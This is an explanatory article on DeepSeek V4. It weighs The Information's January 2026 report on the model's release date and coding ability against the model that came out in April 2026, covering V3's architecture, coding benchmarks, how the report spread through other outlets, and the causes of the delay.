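# The January 2026 report on DeepSeek V4, and how it compares with the model released

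## DeepSeek and its models before V4

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company released a preview on 24 April 2026. On 9 January, the technology news site The Information had reported that V4 would be released around the Lunar New Year in mid-February, and that it beat Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models at coding in DeepSeek's internal tests. Other clues that month were two research papers, an unexplained model name in DeepSeek's public code, and a series of anonymous leaks. Judging these clues requires knowing what DeepSeek had already built and how people measure a model's coding skill.

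### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with university classmates. High-Flyer paid for the research, and DeepSeek took no outside money until mid-2026. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026).

DeepSeek releases its main models as open weights. Anyone may download the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek keeps the training data private. Once a model is out, outsiders can check rumours about its size or design against the files. They cannot check claims about internal tests, because they never see the tasks.

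### V3 and the parts of a language model

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Every flagship model it released over the next fifteen months was based on V3.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might split "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

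According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. It has a design called a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain 256 sub-networks, the experts, and a small router. The router compares the token's current vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with a reference vector for each expert. It sends the token to the eight best matches and adds up their outputs in proportion to how well each matched. It might send "def" at the start of a Python function and "violin" in a concert review to very different sets of experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek models, puts the active share at about one eighteenth of the network. That is more than the one in 32 experts the router selects, because some parts, including the attention layers and an expert that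 all tokens share, run every time. This design lets V3 store as much as a very large model with far less computation than it would need if it used all its parameters on every token.

Attention is the step that passes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Suppose a program sets a variable named "discount" near the top, and two hundred lines later the model has to finish a formula for the price. A strong match between the current query and the key of the earlier "discount" helps the model use the right name.

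The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in what is called the KV cache. To write the 1,001st token, the model reads 1,000 stored entries instead of recomputing them. The cache takes more memory with every token. V3 reduces this by storing a short compressed vector per token and expanding it on use. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* describes this as trading an extra matrix multiplication for a smaller cache. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, count 656 bytes per token for a later model that kept the scheme. Each layer of the network has its own cache, so 128,000 tokens take about 84 megabytes per layer.

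Those 128,000 tokens are also V3's context window, the most text it can process at once. A long novel roughly fills it. A bug report and a few source files fit easily, but the full code of a large software project can run to millions of tokens.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. Given "The capital of France is", for example, training adjusts the parameters so that "Paris" becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million hours of graphics-chip time. DeepSeek then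 used 119,000 hours to extend the context window to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, and 5,000 hours for post-training. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the whole run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

### A year of building on one base

R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3's base model with different post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a simple program graded them, checking mathematical answers against the known result and running computer code on test cases. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Although DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to go back over its own steps.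 For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example conversations and a second round of reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. R1's release made DeepSeek famous and helped set off a steep one-day fall in Nvidia's shares.

The next big update, V3.1, came out on 21 August 2025. DeepSeek had continued V3's pre-training on another 840 billion tokens to improve its handling of long texts, and had combined R1's slow reasoning and V3's quick answers in one model with a switch between them. A small correction, V3.1-Terminus, followed in September. V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with a form of attention that needed less compute, came out a week later.

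DeepSeek released V3.2, the finished version, on 1 December 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). It has exactly the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but different post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, compared with about 0.2% for V3. Much of that budget went on training the model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps. This training included some 24,000 programming tasks that DeepSeek built from real projects on GitHub. V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, up from 67.8% for V3.2-Exp.

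### Sparse attention in V3.2

Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the total work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the only architectural change between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2, reduces this work in two steps.

First, a small module that DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, the score is

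I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU( q(t, j) · k(s) )

Here *q* and *k* are small queries and keys used only by the indexer, *j* runs over its few parallel heads, and *w* is the weight given to each head. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a head with no match adds nothing. Second, a selector keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the full attention step reads only those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the entries. In the earlier example, the indexer has to rank the line that defines "discount" among the top 2,048 for the full attention step to read it.

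DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, with full attention still on, to reproduce full attention's pattern of weights. This stage used 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it could adapt to attending only to the selected tokens.

V3.2-Exp seems to have lost very little performance by using sparse attention. DeepSeek trained it in the same way as V3.1-Terminus to isolate the effect of that change, and the two models scored about the same. For example, V3.2-Exp scored 74.1% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, against 74.9% for V3.1-Terminus, and had a Codeforces rating of 2121, against 2046. On an outside test of long-text reasoning, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher.

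Two costs remain. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its own work grows with the square of the length, though each comparison is cheap. And the memory problem is untouched, since any token might make the next selection and the model has to keep them all. As vLLM's developers found when they added support for V3.2-Exp, the indexer even needs a second cache of its own. (V4's attention compresses the stored entries as well as selecting among them.)

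### Why a new base model looked overdue

DeepSeek released its first general language model in November 2023, V2 six months later in May 2024, and V3 seven months after that in December 2024. When The Information published its report, V3 was more than a year old and had no successor. Further training for V3.1 and for sparse attention had added about 12% to V3's original 14.8 trillion tokens. The rest of the year's progress came largely from post-training.

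That approach has a limit, because a model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pre-training. Post-training is good at teaching it to use what it has. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company wrote that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had gone through less total training computation, and that the company planned to scale up pre-training. It also thought the gap between open and closed models was widening. In September, DeepSeek had described V3.2-Exp as "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", a phrase Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Debuts ‘Sparse Attention’ Next-Generation AI Model* (2025).

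Whether a new model was overdue is a matter of judgement. Raschka saw people on social media dismiss the team as a one-hit wonder, but he thought a year between major releases was reasonable given the work involved. He also suspected that DeepSeek might be preparing a separate reasoning model, R2, so the form of the next release was less obvious then than it is now. Still, anyone could have guessed in January 2026 that a new base model was coming, so a rumour was of little use unless it was right about the date, the scores or the design.

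DeepSeek pre-trained V4 from scratch on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as it used for V3. In April 2026 it announced two V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (DeepSeek, 2026).

### What the coding tests measure

The Information's main claim was about coding, and "coding" covers at least three different skills that researchers test separately.

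The oldest kind of test uses contest problems, which are short, self-contained puzzles with a precise statement and hidden test cases. LiveCodeBench collects them from programming contest sites and records when each one appeared, so that testers can leave out problems that may have been in a model's training data. A score of 83% means the model's first attempt passes all the hidden tests on 83% of the problems. DeepSeek tested V3.2 on problems from August 2024 to April 2025. The newest of those were seven months old when the model came out, which makes filtering by date somewhat less reliable.

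Codeforces is a contest site, and its scores are ratings like those in chess. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger side should finish ahead about ten times as often as it finishes behind. V3.2 scored 2386 and GPT-5 scored 2537, so GPT-5 should finish ahead of V3.2 roughly 70% of the time. Ratings also depend on how long a model may think. V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek trained with a looser limit on length, reached 2701 but used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with 42,000 for V3.2.

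SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. It consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and human engineers have checked that each is solvable. The model receives the project's code and the problem report, and has to find the fault and change the right files. Then the project's tests run. The ones that failed because of the fault must now pass, and the ones that passed before must still pass. The score is the percentage of problems that meet both conditions. DeepSeek's GitHub training tasks have the same structure, so V3.2 was trained extensively on this kind of problem. SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, uses the same method but with longer repairs across more files, some of them in private commercial code. Models score lower on Pro, and its percentages can't be compared directly with those on Verified.

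Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line on an isolated computer and a goal, such as compiling an old program or getting a broken server to run. A script inspects the machine at the end, and the score is the share of goals met. Software called a framework passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output, and its settings affect the score considerably. V3.2 scored 46.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with reasoning on and 37.1% with reasoning off. In another framework, also with reasoning off, it scored 39.3%.

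These are the results that DeepSeek published in December 2025, a month before the rumours about V4:

| Test | V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (% solved) | 83.3 | 64.0 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2386 | 1480 | 2537 | 2708 |
| SWE-bench Verified (% resolved) | 73.1 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% completed) | 46.4 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 54.2 |

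On these figures, a DeepSeek model was already ahead of a Claude model on three of four coding tests, and ahead of GPT-5 on one. On software repair, V3.2 and GPT-5 were only 1.8 points apart, or nine problems out of 500, and V3.2's own score varied between 72 and 74 depending on the framework and reasoning mode DeepSeek used. Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, a week before V3.2 came out, but DeepSeek's comparison does not include it.

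## What The Information reported on 9 January 2026

The Information published its report on a Friday at 5:11 a.m. California time, under the headline "DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability". Non-subscribers could read only the first two paragraphs, so most people learned the rest from other outlets' paraphrases, some of which added claims that weren't in the report.

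### The claims and their hedges

In the open paragraphs, The Information reported that DeepSeek was likely to launch V4, the successor to V3, in the coming weeks. It also reported that V4 had outperformed existing models, such as Claude and the GPT series, at coding in initial tests that DeepSeek staff ran on internal benchmarks. The Information attributed all of this to two people with direct knowledge of the launch plan.

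The South Korean technology site DigitalToday described the rest of the report in more detail. It said DeepSeek planned to release V4 around the Lunar New Year in mid-February, but the schedule could change. V4 was reportedly significantly better at handling very long coding prompts, which could help developers working on complex software. The model had also become better at finding patterns in data at every stage of training, without losing performance. One source said V4's answers would be better organised, which The Information took as a sign of stronger reasoning.

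The name V4 was news because outsiders did not know whether to expect a V4, an R2 or both. Six days after the report, analysts in The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, were still discussing both as possible releases.

The date was easier to guess. In 2026 the Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, 39 days after the report, which fits "the coming weeks" reasonably well. DeepSeek had released R1 nine days before the same holiday in 2025, and Lyall called the new plan a familiar playbook in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy*. Someone with no inside knowledge could have guessed mid-February from the R1 release alone, so even a correct date would have been only modest evidence that the sources were well informed.

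The coding claim was more hedged than its retellings. The tests were "initial", so the model was probably unfinished, and later training can change coding scores considerably, as it had between V3.2-Exp and V3.2. V4 could therefore have improved between January and its release. The comparison was with "existing" models, meaning those available when DeepSeek ran the tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI could also have released better models before V4 came out.

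The tasks in internal benchmarks are not on the internet, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. But DeepSeek chose the tasks, the scoring and the settings for the rival models. If most of the tasks came from bugs that its own engineers had fixed, in the programming languages and tools they use every day, V4 might do very well on them and still do worse than Claude on projects from outside the company.

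The report of "progress" with long prompts did not specify a length. "Progress" could refer to a larger context window or to a better ability to find and connect information within it. For example, a developer might paste in twenty source files and ask why a payment sometimes goes through twice, when the cause is a line in the third file that conflicts with one in the eighteenth. To answer, a model needs a context window large enough for all the files and must also find and connect the two lines.

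The training claim is unclear, and its wording fits two different problems. Large training runs sometimes become unstable, with sudden jumps in the model's error. Models can also lose old skills while learning new ones, as when heavy training on code makes a model worse at ordinary conversation. The Information gave no measurement that would show which one was meant.

### The sources, and what they left out

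The Information cited two people for this report, fewer than for two earlier stories about DeepSeek. It had cited six in December 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and three in August for a story about DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips. The two people could also agree because both heard the same thing at the same meeting. The Information described them as having direct knowledge of the launch plan, which does not establish that either had run the coding tests or seen the full results.

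The byline was "The Information Staff", so readers could not look up the reporters' past work on DeepSeek. The site's record on unreleased models was mixed. In June 2025 it described R2 as a highly anticipated upcoming model, but the list of releases on DeepSeek's website, which runs to November 2026, does not include R2.

The report did not give V4's size, price or architecture, or say which chips DeepSeek had used. It also did not specify the benchmarks, the versions of Claude and GPT that V4 had beaten, or the margin.

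The unspecified model versions matter most for the coding claim. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, V4 had to score just over four points higher than V3.2 to beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, and almost eight points higher to beat Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, which scored 80.9%. The same problem applies to OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.2 scored about 80%, roughly five points more than the older GPT-5.

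### How the news agencies relayed it

Reuters first ran a two-sentence item, *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026). It included the launch month and the phrase "strong coding capabilities", but not the comparison with Claude and GPT. Reuters added that it could not immediately verify the report.

A longer Reuters version, under the same headline, narrowed the date to mid-February. It also included the comparison with V4's rivals, but said the tests suggested V4 "could outperform" them, whereas The Information had written that the tests showed V4 doing so. Reuters used stronger wording than DigitalToday about long prompts, writing of "breakthroughs" rather than significant progress. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

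Many outlets reprinted the Reuters text, including CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster. CGTN's copy relied on the same two people and included the statement that Reuters could not verify the report, so it was not official confirmation, though a reader might have read it that way.

In The Information's newsletter of 12 January, Amir Efrati and Rocket Drew summed up the 9 January story in half a sentence, as a scoop about a model that insiders considered great at coding. By 15 January DeepSeek had declined to comment on the reported date, according to The Star, and people in the industry were already speculating about delays. DeepSeek neither confirmed nor denied any of the report, and no other outlet appears to have found its own source.

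### What the retellings added

The release date was the first detail to become more specific. On the day of the report, Kiledjian (2026), in a personal blog post titled *DeepSeek V4*, accurately gave the target as mid-February and put 17 February in brackets as the date of the holiday. The cryptocurrency site Cryptopolitan then wrote, in *DeepSeek V4 rumored to outperform ChatGPT and Claude in long-context coding*, that DeepSeek was reportedly planning to release V4 on 17 February itself.

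Cryptopolitan's headline also merged two separate claims from The Information's report: that V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding, and that it had improved at handling long coding prompts. The combined claim, that V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding with long prompts, may have been true, but neither source is on record as saying it, and testing it would take a different experiment.

The Information did not name the benchmarks, but CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, presented them in *deepseek v4 rumored to launch during spring festival* as a leaked SWE-bench result above both Claude and the current GPT models. CometAPI did tell readers to treat the release date as provisional.

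Some retellings attributed the report's claims to the wrong source. DevX's *DeepSeek Set To Debut V4 Model* slightly shortened The Information's opening sentence, a journalist's summary, and presented it as a quotation from one of the anonymous sources. PaperAgent's *DeepSeek V4 Unveiled* attributed the announcement of the release to DeepSeek itself. The summary at the top of that page also credits V4 with published training costs, failed experiments and a safety report, but the body of the page makes clear that these come from DeepSeek's updated paper on R1.

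The additions about V4's design mostly began as reasonable guesses. Techzine's *DeepSeek to release V4 AI model with powerful coding capabilities in February* attributed the progress on long prompts to the sparse attention in V3.2-Exp. Sparse attention was DeepSeek's newest published method for long texts, so the inference was sensible, but Techzine stated it as fact. Kiledjian wrote that V4 "likely" used mHC, a method for keeping training stable that DeepSeek had just published. Cryptopolitan dropped the "likely" and wrote that DeepSeek was using mHC to train its models.

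Introl, a company that installs AI hardware, published the most elaborate version. Its *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch* said that V4 included Engram, a lookup memory that DeepSeek described in a paper on 13 January, four days after The Information's report. Introl also listed an expected size of more than 700 billion parameters, a context window of over a million tokens, and a price below $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens.

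Several of the forty references in Introl's article do not support the text. Introl says, citing "internal reports" via Techzine, that V4 could fix bugs that sent other models into loops, but Techzine's short article does not mention this. Introl also credits mHC with allowing "aggressive parameter expansion", a phrase that researchers in the South China Morning Post's story had used about Engram. Its source for the million-token window is a page by the phone maker Vertu about a "leaked" code repository, although Introl's references include the Engram code that DeepSeek had publicly released.

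These details then circulated as part of the news about V4. In February the marketing blog gaga.art was advertising V4's "Breakthrough Engram Memory Architecture" together with a tenfold cost reduction. (Benchmark screenshots and other unsigned claims spread alongside the retellings, but they had no traceable source at all.)

After V4 came out, retrospectives tended to judge all of these claims together. *DeepSeek V4 Rumors vs Reality* (Jerry, 2026), a page from the model reseller EvoLink, scores seven claims from before the release. Only the date and the coding comparison clearly come from The Information, while the price forecasts and the claim about Engram came from elsewhere. Jerry's main complaint is that people repeated a speculative date as though DeepSeek had published a schedule. This is a fair criticism of Cryptopolitan, but less fair to The Information, which had two sources for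 an approximate date and warned that it could change.

### Claims that outsiders could check

Without the additions, the report contains four claims that someone outside DeepSeek could test against a released model. The Information did not define terms such as "around" or "outperformed", so the thresholds here are judgements.

| Claim | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| V4 is the successor to V3 | DeepSeek's next main model has a newly pre-trained base and is called V4 | DeepSeek updates V3's base again, or releases R2 or something else in V4's place |
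| Release around the Lunar New Year | The public can use V4 at some point between 3 February and 3 March 2026 | V4 comes out after 3 March, or never |
| Better than Claude and GPT at coding | V4 beats the best Claude and GPT models of early January on most public coding tests, including software repair | Those models beat V4 on most of the tests, or V4 wins only on contest puzzles |
| Progress with very long coding prompts | V4 accepts far more than V3.2's 128,000 tokens and can still use details from anywhere in the text | The limit barely changes, or accuracy collapses well before the new limit |

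The date range allows two weeks on either side of the holiday, which is generous for a forecast made less than six weeks ahead, but V4 came out more than seven weeks after the range ended. The report warned that the schedule could change, and DeepSeek may have been aiming for February, so the delay is not a good reason to accuse the sources of inventing the plan. But if the warning excused any delay, no release date could have proved the report wrong.

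The fairest models to compare V4 with on the coding claim are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because they were on sale when the report appeared and the sources spoke of existing models. A separate comparison with the models Anthropic and OpenAI were selling by April is also worth making, because it would matter more to someone choosing a model then. Both comparisons have to use public tests. A good result would make the January report more believable but wouldn't confirm it, because DeepSeek may have used quite different tasks for its internal tests.

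The tests have to include software repair because V3.2 still trailed Claude and GPT on SWE-bench Verified. V3.2 was already strong on contest puzzles, so another good result there would have revealed little about V4.

DeepSeek states the context window for each model, so the advertised length is easy to check. Testing whether V4 can use what it reads in a long prompt requires an experiment, such as placing facts at different depths in a long text and asking questions that depend on several of them. A model might find a single odd sentence among a million tokens and still fail to connect the two conflicting lines in the payment example.

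The claims about training and about better organised answers are too vague for the table. DeepSeek could publish a record of V4's training error that showed no sudden jumps, but outsiders couldn't verify it because the released files contain only the finished parameters. A tester could show people pairs of answers from V3.2 and V4 and ask which were clearer. V4 might well win, but so might almost any newer model, and clearly organised answers can still be wrong.

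## The release date, and what was released

DeepSeek had not released a new model by the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026. Its list of releases has nothing between V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and the V4 preview on 24 April 2026, so the date in The Information's January report was 66 days too early. Journalists gave several more dates in the meantime, some of which were also wrong.

### From mid-February to late April

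DeepSeek spent part of the winter preparing V4 for Chinese chips. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), published on 25 February, the company had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with the model but left out Nvidia and AMD. Chipmakers use early access to tune the low-level code that runs a model, so that it is fast on their hardware at release. Leaving out Nvidia was unusual because DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers.

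labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026) describes an earlier handover, summarising an unnamed press article from about March. According to that article, DeepSeek gave a small version of V4 to the developers of open-source frameworks (the software that outsiders use to run a model) around January. A company takes steps like these when it expects to launch soon, so they make it more likely that The Information's sources were describing a real plan.

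The next date came on 24 February, when Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the release could come "as soon as next week", which set only an earliest date. The Financial Times was firmer, reporting on 28 February that the release would come the following week, according to Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* added that V4 should arrive before the Two Sessions, China's annual political meetings, which began on 4 March.

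No model appeared that week. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) reported that the Financial Times's sources had also described V4 as able to generate text, images and video, but the released model handles only text. The Chinese technology site 36Kr later reported that DeepSeek had postponed work on generating images and video because it was short of computing power and cash. The sources may have been describing an old plan, or may have known less than they seemed to.

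After that, the forecasts moved to April. Dataconomy relayed a report from the Chinese outlet Whale Lab that V4 would launch that month, and labindex's summary also gave April as a possibility. On 3 April The Information reported that the launch was likely "in the next few weeks". A few days later, AFP's *Waiting for DeepSeek* still described V4 as "nowhere in sight".

The later clues came from closer to the company. On 8 April, DeepSeek added a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode" to its website, and people in the industry guessed that Expert Mode used a test version of V4. On 10 April, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was aiming for late April, a plan Chinese media attributed to an internal message from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A researcher named Zhang then posted about V4, and CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected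 this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) reported on 20 April that the industry took the post as a teaser. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April.

| Reported | Source | Date given | When V4 came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information | Around 17 February | 66 days later |
| 24 February | Reuters | As soon as the next week | Nearly seven weeks after that week |
| 28 February | Financial Times, relayed by TechNode | The next week | Nearly seven weeks after that week |
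| March | Whale Lab, relayed by Dataconomy | April | Within the month |
| 3 April | The Information | The next few weeks | Three weeks later |
| 10 April | CnTechPost | Late April | Within the period |
| 20 April | CnTechPost | That week | Within the week |

The Financial Times missed the release date by more than Whale Lab did, although it was forecasting only a week ahead. Whale Lab had an easier target, a whole month rather than a single week. The Information said "the coming weeks" in January and used almost the same words in April. The model came out fifteen weeks after the first report and three weeks after the second.

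### Preparing V4 for Huawei's chips

The sixteen-month gap between V3 and V4 is separate from the slip in V4's release from February to April. Whatever caused the slip must have happened after 9 January or been unknown to The Information's sources. DeepSeek staff had already run coding tests by 9 January, so some version of V4 existed by then.

The most common explanation is that DeepSeek was moving V4 from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers usually write the fastest parts of a model's code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To run the model on Ascend, engineers have to replace those parts, check that the new code gives the same results, and tune it until it is fast enough to be worth using. DeepSeek had spent "the past few months" rewriting pieces of V4's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on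 Huawei chips* (2026), which relayed The Information's April report.

The timing fits the delay well, but work done during a delay didn't necessarily cause it, and only some accounts say that it did. 36Kr, in a passage translated in the ChinaTalk newsletter's article *DeepSeek V4*, blamed the move of DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia to Ascend, together with changes in how the company made decisions. CGTN (2026) blamed chips alone and explicitly ruled out training instability. Its account deserves some caution, because CGTN is a Chinese state channel and the government had been pressing companies to use domestic chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that moving from Nvidia to Ascend would need "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development, but she was describing what one would expect, not what she knew had happened.

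It also matters whether DeepSeek was moving V4's training or only its inference (running the finished model for users). Training needs far more computation in one place, and a fault can ruin weeks of work. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips and then serve it on Huawei's. Reuters's February report on early access was about performance tuning before a launch, while 36Kr wrote about the training framework.

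DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, has one piece of first-hand evidence about Ascend. In a mixture of experts, the experts sit on different chips, and tokens have to be sent to the right chip and back. DeepSeek split the experts into small groups so that one group can compute while the tokens for the next are still on their way. It validated this scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and reported that it made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without it. This is good evidence that an important part of V4 ran on Ascend before the release, but not that DeepSeek trained V4 there.

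A shortage of chips for serving the model may also have mattered. In a footnote to its Chinese announcement, translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek wrote that a lack of high-end computing power limited how much use of V4-Pro it could support. It expected to cut the price considerably once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 supernodes, large clusters of linked chips, in the second half of the year. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to offer V4 themselves, and The Information reported that mass production was due to begin only in April. DeepSeek therefore had a reason not to launch in February, before those chips existed in quantity, but nobody has reported that it waited for them.

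### The Nvidia reports

The Information reported in December 2025 that the smuggled chips were several thousand Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced type, which US rules bar from export to China. A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters in February and said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, but said DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips for training. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of the smuggling, which it called "far-fetched".

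DeepSeek does not claim in its technical report to have trained V4 on Ascend chips. Huawei offered the model its "full support" on launch day, according to the headline of Gordon (2026), *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, but a chip can run a model without having been used to train it. The blog post *DeepSeek V4 special* mentions a statement by Huawei that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but described the company as stuck with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, which conflicts with the American official's account. Some of these claims could be true together, since a company can use different chips for different models or stages of training. The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for most of the training, but their generation is uncertain.

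None of this shows that a lack of Nvidia chips caused the delay. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told AFP that the long wait pointed to "friction" in building advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best hardware. He inferred the shortage from the delay, so his remark isn't evidence that the shortage caused it. If the smuggling reports are right, DeepSeek had at least some of the chips it wanted.

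### Unstable training

In its technical report, DeepSeek also described "notable instability challenges" in training V4. The loss, a measure of the model's error, sometimes jumped during pre-training. The simplest remedy is a rollback, in which engineers reload a copy of the model saved before the jump and resume training from there. DeepSeek found that rollbacks helped only temporarily, because they didn't remove the cause of the spikes and the spikes came back.

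DeepSeek traced the spikes to outliers, or abnormally large values, in the mixture-of-experts layers. The router seemed to make the outliers worse. Its choice of experts affects the vectors that later routers receive. DeepSeek describes this as a vicious cycle and used two methods to counter it.

The first, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts using older parameters. At training step *t*, the network processes the text with its current parameters, θ(t), but uses routing choices made with the parameters from some steps earlier, θ(t − Δt). If the gap were five steps, for example, then at step 995 the system would fetch the text meant for step 1,000, work out which experts each token should go to, and store those choices until step 1,000. The latest change to the parameters therefore could not immediately alter both the calculation and the routing.

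Anticipatory Routing makes each training step take about 20% longer, so DeepSeek does not leave it on. When a monitor detects a loss spike, it triggers a short rollback and turns on Anticipatory Routing for a while before returning to normal training. DeepSeek described the overall overhead as negligible.

The second method limits the large values directly. Each expert contains a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers, a linear part and a gate. DeepSeek kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10. With these limits, two values of 50 produce about 100 instead of about 2,500. DeepSeek reported that neither method harmed the model's performance, but said it could not fully explain why they worked.

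CGTN was wrong if it meant that V4 had no such trouble. It may still have been right that instability did not cause the slip. DeepSeek does not date the spikes, but they occurred during training, which must have been well advanced before staff could compare V4 with Claude. 36Kr's sources described "a relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025, and ChinaTalk thought a failed run had probably delayed V4 by months. A failure then helps explain why V4 did not come out in 2025, but it happened about half a year before anyone told The Information to expect a mid-February launch.

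Instability could still have mattered, because V4 is two models and the January tests may have used the smaller one while the larger was still in training. labindex's mention of a small version in January fits this, but no source states it directly.

### How firm the February date was

The sources may have passed on a hopeful date. Labindex calls mid-February the "optimistic timeline" for V4. It also describes DeepSeek as a company without explicit deadlines, where most people leave the office between six and seven in the evening. If that is accurate, a launch date inside DeepSeek was less firm than one at a company that had booked a venue and bought advertising.

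DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Flash on 31 July, missing a target again. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) noted that the company had aimed for mid-July and that V4-Pro was still missing.

The release therefore most likely slipped because the target date was not firm and the work on Huawei's chips took longer than planned. 36Kr's insiders support the explanation about the chips, and the reports from February and April date that work to the months of the delay. The training instability is better documented than either cause, because DeepSeek described it in detail, but most of it probably happened too early to explain the delay.

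### What came out on 24 April

DeepSeek released two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. In its model card, a short document describing a model, DeepSeek (2026) lists both as text-only, with three settings for how long they reason before answering. They use the same basic design at different sizes:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
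| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Routed experts in each expert layer | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Context window (tokens) | 128,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3 but uses about 3% of them for each token, compared with V3's 5.5%. V4-Flash is less than half V3's size, but its base model beat V3.2's on most of the tests DeepSeek ran. DeepSeek credited better data and training as well as the new design.

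Both models came with open weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. ChinaTalk pointed out that several other Chinese laboratories were moving towards closed models.

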